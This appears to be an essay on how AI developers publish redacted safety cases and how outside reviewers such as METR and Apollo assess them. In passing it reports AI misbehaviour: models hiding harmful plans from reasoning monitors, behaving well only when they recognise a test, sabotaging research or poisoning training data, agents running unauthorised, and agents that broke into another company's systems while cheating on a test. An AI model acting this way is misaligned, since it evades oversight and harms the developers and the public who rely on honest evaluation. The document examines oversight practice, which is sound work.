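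Conjecture's policy makes secrets hard to release. Anyone can ask for a new project to be secret, and the chief executive, Connor Leahy, has to justify a refusal. To make a secret project public, everyone on it must agree, then Leahy, and then a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Agreement becomes less likely as the group grows. If ten people each independently had a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, all ten would agree only about 35 per cent of the time. Readers on LessWrong noticed that this would make widely shared secrets the hardest to release. One also warned that Leahy, as the only person who knew every secret, would have nobody to discuss the whole strategy with.

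The people quoted here would therefore treat the same uncertain result quite differently:

| | Starting position | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI in 2018 | Internal | An explicit decision, usually for an expected benefit to safety |
| Hubinger's exception | Public | A judgement that publishing poses a meaningful risk |
| Conjecture | Secret, if the project could conceivably advance capabilities | Agreement of the whole project, Leahy and most of the outside reviewers |
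| *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* | Public | Strong evidence for all four conditions |

### Publishing the theorem and hiding its use

A developer can also publish part of a result and keep the rest secret. For example, it could publish the theorem about the tank's pressure and withhold only the two numbers in its own controller. Critics could then check the theorem, and students could learn from it. If the developer had followed MIRI's policy, the tank's owner would have heard only that some researchers felt they were making progress.

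The published part can help people reconstruct the hidden part, as earlier papers helped people reconstruct Google's circuits. A visible omission can also be a clue. *Can Knowledge Hurt You* gives the example of the Smyth report, the American government's general account of how its scientists built the atomic bomb. Two public editions appeared in 1945, and the later one omitted a few sentences about fission products that hinder further fission, so anyone who owned both could see which fact had become sensitive.

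Publishing a safety proof without the design also requires a theorem that is harmless to state. MIRI was looking for a new kind of optimiser and wanted to keep it secret, but stating a theorem that such an optimiser keeps to its goal would have required defining the optimiser. MIRI may not have had such a theorem, since Soares said the case for the new work still rested mostly on abstract arguments. His solution to the tiling problem was a better candidate for publication. If it had been stated in the same idealised terms as MIRI's published papers, a rival would have learned very little from it about how to build anything.

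## Published safety arguments with parts removed

Nobody can prove that a large language model is safe, so the companies that build the largest ones publish safety arguments supported by tests, and remove the passages they consider sensitive. Sometimes they also let an outside organisation read the removed passages and tell the public whether the removals matter.

These arguments are safety cases, like the hypothetical one built on debate. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases to argue that a system is safe to deploy. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, arguing that developers of the most advanced models should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to train as well as to release.

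### What a safety case can lose

A safety case consists of claims, evidence for them, and arguments that connect the two. Suppose the developer of the valve controller can't find a proof and writes a safety case instead. The claim is that the valve will never open beyond 80 per cent on the real tank. The evidence is a log of a million test readings, in which the highest opening was 79.6 per cent. The argument is that the test pressures covered the same range as the tank's, so the valve should behave the same way there.

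The developer can delete the controller's two secret weights without weakening this case, because they don't appear in the argument. Deleting the log but keeping the figure of 79.6 weakens it somewhat. Readers can still follow the argument, but they have to trust either the developer's figure or a reviewer who has seen the log.

If the developer deletes the range of test pressures, the public version no longer supports its conclusion, because readers can't tell whether the tests resembled real use. If a reviewer assures them that the range was adequate, they have to accept that judgement without being able to follow it. It would be worse to delete, without marking the gap, a paragraph reporting that the gauge jammed twice during the tests, because readers wouldn't know there was anything to ask about.

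### Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4

The best-documented example is a pilot that Anthropic published in October 2025 as practice for reports its own policy might later require. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) consider whether the model Claude Opus 4 might, on its own initiative, contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, for instance by corrupting its successors' training data. They conclude the risk is very low but not negligible.

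The report rests on three general claims about Opus 4: it is unreliable at highly complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and it is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next. The report then goes through nine routes to catastrophe and lists what makes each unlikely.

It also includes a table of the claims its conclusion depends on, with an example of what would cast doubt on each. One claim is that progress is gradual. This would be in doubt if a new model had at least five times as much reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) as the last model the report covered, or if its earlier training brought gains equivalent to five times the computing power. The table helps a reviewer see which omissions would matter.

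Anthropic (2025) removed text that would help people misuse AI or would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. The missing passages concern how the company filters training data and trains its models, how one generation differs from the next, and how its internal research is going. Much of this detail could help others build more capable models. The public version marks each gap where it occurs.

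### What the outside reviewer saw

Anthropic gave the full text to METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes what it received:

| Subject | What the public can read | What METR received |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in scale between models | That Anthropic made a rough estimate | The estimate and some of the method behind it |
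| Anthropic's internal review of the report | A redacted version | The full draft |
| Why Opus 4 fell below Anthropic's threshold for dangerous autonomy | The evidence in the model's published documentation | Internal evidence as well |
| Assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm | METR's list of assumptions | Anthropic's answers |

One assumption on the list was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would hide dangerous abilities. METR wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers, which is reassuring but weak evidence.

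METR's questions led Anthropic to correct the report. Opus 4 can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Anthropic monitors this text for signs of harmful plans. If training penalises a model for writing down such plans, it may learn to leave them out of the text and still act on them. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on Opus 4 to do this. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. It attributed the mistake to internal miscommunication that it discovered only because of METR's questions.

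A cryptographic commitment would not have prevented this, because Anthropic would have committed to a statement it believed. A proof about the training might have exposed the mistake, but only if someone had thought to ask for that proof.

METR also had to rely on Anthropic's estimate of growth in scale. It learned how Anthropic had calculated the estimate but could not directly verify the result. The estimate uses "effective compute", the computing power that a model would have needed if training methods had stayed the same.

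### Whether the omissions mattered

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered what kind of information was missing, whether Anthropic's reasons were good, whether Anthropic had weighed its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether any redaction affected METR's disagreements with the report. METR found the redactions small, accurately marked and justified on balance. Publishing the details would plausibly have helped competitors, and would have done little for safety or even harmed it.

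Only one group of omissions mattered to METR's assessment. The safety case rests partly on the claims that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and that a later version, Opus 4.1, was not dramatically more capable than Opus 4. METR asked Anthropic to summarise the withheld evidence for these claims. The final version says that reviewers received an estimate of the growth in scale from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4, but doesn't give the number. It also withholds some details of how Opus 4.1 compares with Opus 4. Readers know that a fivefold jump would undermine the argument, but they can't measure the step to Opus 4.1 themselves.

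Anthropic argues that Opus 4.1 triggers none of the conditions in its table, so rivals can also infer that the step from Opus 4 was less than fivefold on both measures. This limit is loose enough to reveal little, like a promise that the valve never opens beyond 90 per cent when it actually stays below 80.

METR's disagreements were mostly about the reasoning. An earlier draft of its review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. After Anthropic revised the report, the review listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, a few of them new. METR's main objection was that Opus 4 might act on harmful goals "instinctively", without reasoning about them in writing. It might also recognise a test without writing that it had, and behave well only during the test.

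The remaining significant issue was that Anthropic hadn't explained how it decided that poisoning training data or sabotaging safety research would require complex actions. METR pointed out that current systems might be able to do either if the company took no precautions. METR had the full text, so redaction didn't cause this gap, and gaps of this kind can matter more than redacted passages.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Because of a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic checked METR's review for confidential information before publication. METR says Anthropic made no changes. Readers can't verify this, but the criticisms in the published review make it more believable.

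### When Anthropic must admit a reviewer

Anthropic then made the practice part of its company policy. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from 8 July, it promises a Risk Report every three to six months. It aims to remove as little as possible from these reports, but may make cuts for reasons that include obeying the law and protecting intellectual property, public safety or personal privacy. It promises to disclose that each cut exists and aims to justify it briefly, though often only in very general terms.

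The policy requires an outside review only if a report meets two conditions:

- It covers a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly that the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI research has probably helped double the pace of AI progress.
- It is "significantly redacted", meaning that someone with only the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agree with the conclusions.

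GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the first condition a very high bar. A report on a less capable model could omit crucial evidence without meeting it. Any of four parties can decide that a report meets the second condition: Anthropic's chief executive, its board, the officer responsible for the policy, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company. As a partial safeguard, at least 200 employees receive the full report and could object if they think the public version leaves out too much. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request a review itself, according to Anthropic (2026).

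The reviewer sees everything except what Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or keep its legal rights. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic. They may not disclose confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size, which would most help a rival, but they can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of the argument and complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

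Anthropic has also sought reviews that this rule did not require. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but it still gave METR an unredacted report on the model's sabotage risk (METR, 2026). METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the unredacted version contained five passages missing from the public one, and that Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions.

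### A true conclusion with inadequate evidence

A later review shows that a competent reader can judge how well the evidence supports a safety claim, which a cryptographic proof can't do. In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic argued, partly from a survey about how people used the model, that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such surveys unreliably. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

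A zero-knowledge proof could have revealed the miscount, because counting is a calculation, but not that the survey was a poor way to answer the question. METR also noticed that the argument left out the possibility that AI might greatly speed up AI research before it could fully automate that research.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. But by May it had its own test results for Opus 4.6, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field. It therefore agreed that the risk was very low, but maintained that the report hadn't shown this. METR's verdict alone doesn't convey its more useful finding that Anthropic's reasoning might fail for a more capable model.

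### What the law lets companies remove

Anthropic can change the rules it wrote for itself, but some governments have set rules too. Under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), developers must publish safety documents but may redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must keep the full text for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of information they removed and why.

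Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI send their safety reports to the EU's AI Office, which therefore doesn't need a company's invitation to read them. They also publish summaries where necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, but may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. OpenAI (2026) has published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit both the Californian act and the European code.

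### Companies that could leave without notice

When a company invites an outside reviewer, the terms of the invitation affect what the public learns. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to private information about how it used and monitored them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start running without permission on a small scale, but couldn't make such an operation hard to shut down.

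The companies could not veto the public report, and METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements. But each company could remove its own private information from the report, and METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions. Some interesting supporting details were removed without notice.

Any company could also have withdrawn during the project without the public finding out. If a fifth company had joined, disliked what METR was finding and left, the published report would look the same, so a reader can't conclude that every company METR approached was willing to accept its findings.

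METR also admits that its need for good working relationships with the companies influenced how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes omitted unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and its candour about these compromises is a reason to trust it. But readers can't tell how a reviewer less dependent on the companies would have written the report.

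### Evaluators inside the companies

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, while trying to cheat on a security test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model couldn't have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

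In September, Anthropic pledged to admit such evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House that committed them to independent outside auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies already had a joint business group and that Anthropic would pay for the work. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses. Their objection seems right because, even if Accenture's staff are scrupulous, readers can't tell whether the wider relationship affected a judgement about evidence that only Accenture saw.

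By 15 October Anthropic had begun giving METR "employee-like access" too, and METR was to publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious people or reveal commercially sensitive facts about computing power and training. Anthropic therefore shows the information to evaluators, who publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

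OpenAI's programme began less smoothly. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. One of the dismissed employees said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. That would hinder evaluators who rely on employees to learn what the documents leave out.

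On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors can get access to source code, training data and unfinished models, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing the company's own tests of its models' behaviour.

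Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms for publishing its findings. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

Information from conversations is harder to publish. Suppose an employee told Apollo that a monitoring program had been switched off for a week. Apollo could report this only if it verified it independently or OpenAI formally confirmed it. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could tell the public about the refusal and explain how the refusal limited the conclusions.

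Critics think this falls well short of an employee's access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and its choice of assessors but agrees that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

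### Giving the reviewer a claim to test

Evaluators with broad access could still spend months on questions that don't affect whether a system is safe. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they try to verify or refute specific safety claims made by the developer. In the OpenAI pilot, Apollo will examine four:

1. Training did not reward the model for undermining its developers' control.
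2. Strong tests don't provoke it into doing so.
3. It hasn't tried to do so while OpenAI used it internally.
4. If it reasoned about doing so, OpenAI could detect this.

OpenAI says the first assessments complement its own safety cases. With a fixed list of claims, the public can see which ones an assessor confirmed, rejected or couldn't check, even if much of the evidence stays secret. Assessors still have to use judgement. For example, Apollo has to decide whether a test was strong enough to support the second claim, and readers who can't see the test have to trust Apollo's competence.

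Readers now rely on the reviewer to confirm that the developer marked every cut, and on the developer not to alter the full text afterwards. The developer could make alterations easier to detect by publishing a cryptographic commitment to the unredacted report on the day it releases the public version. The reviewer could check the commitment against the copy it read, and a court or regulator that later obtained the full text could confirm that it was the same document.

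The developer could also commit to each missing passage separately and open the commitments one at a time as the details became outdated. Anthropic's figure for the growth in scale between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, for example, may be of little use to a rival in a few years. Once it was revealed, readers could judge whether the growth was as modest as Anthropic's argument requires.
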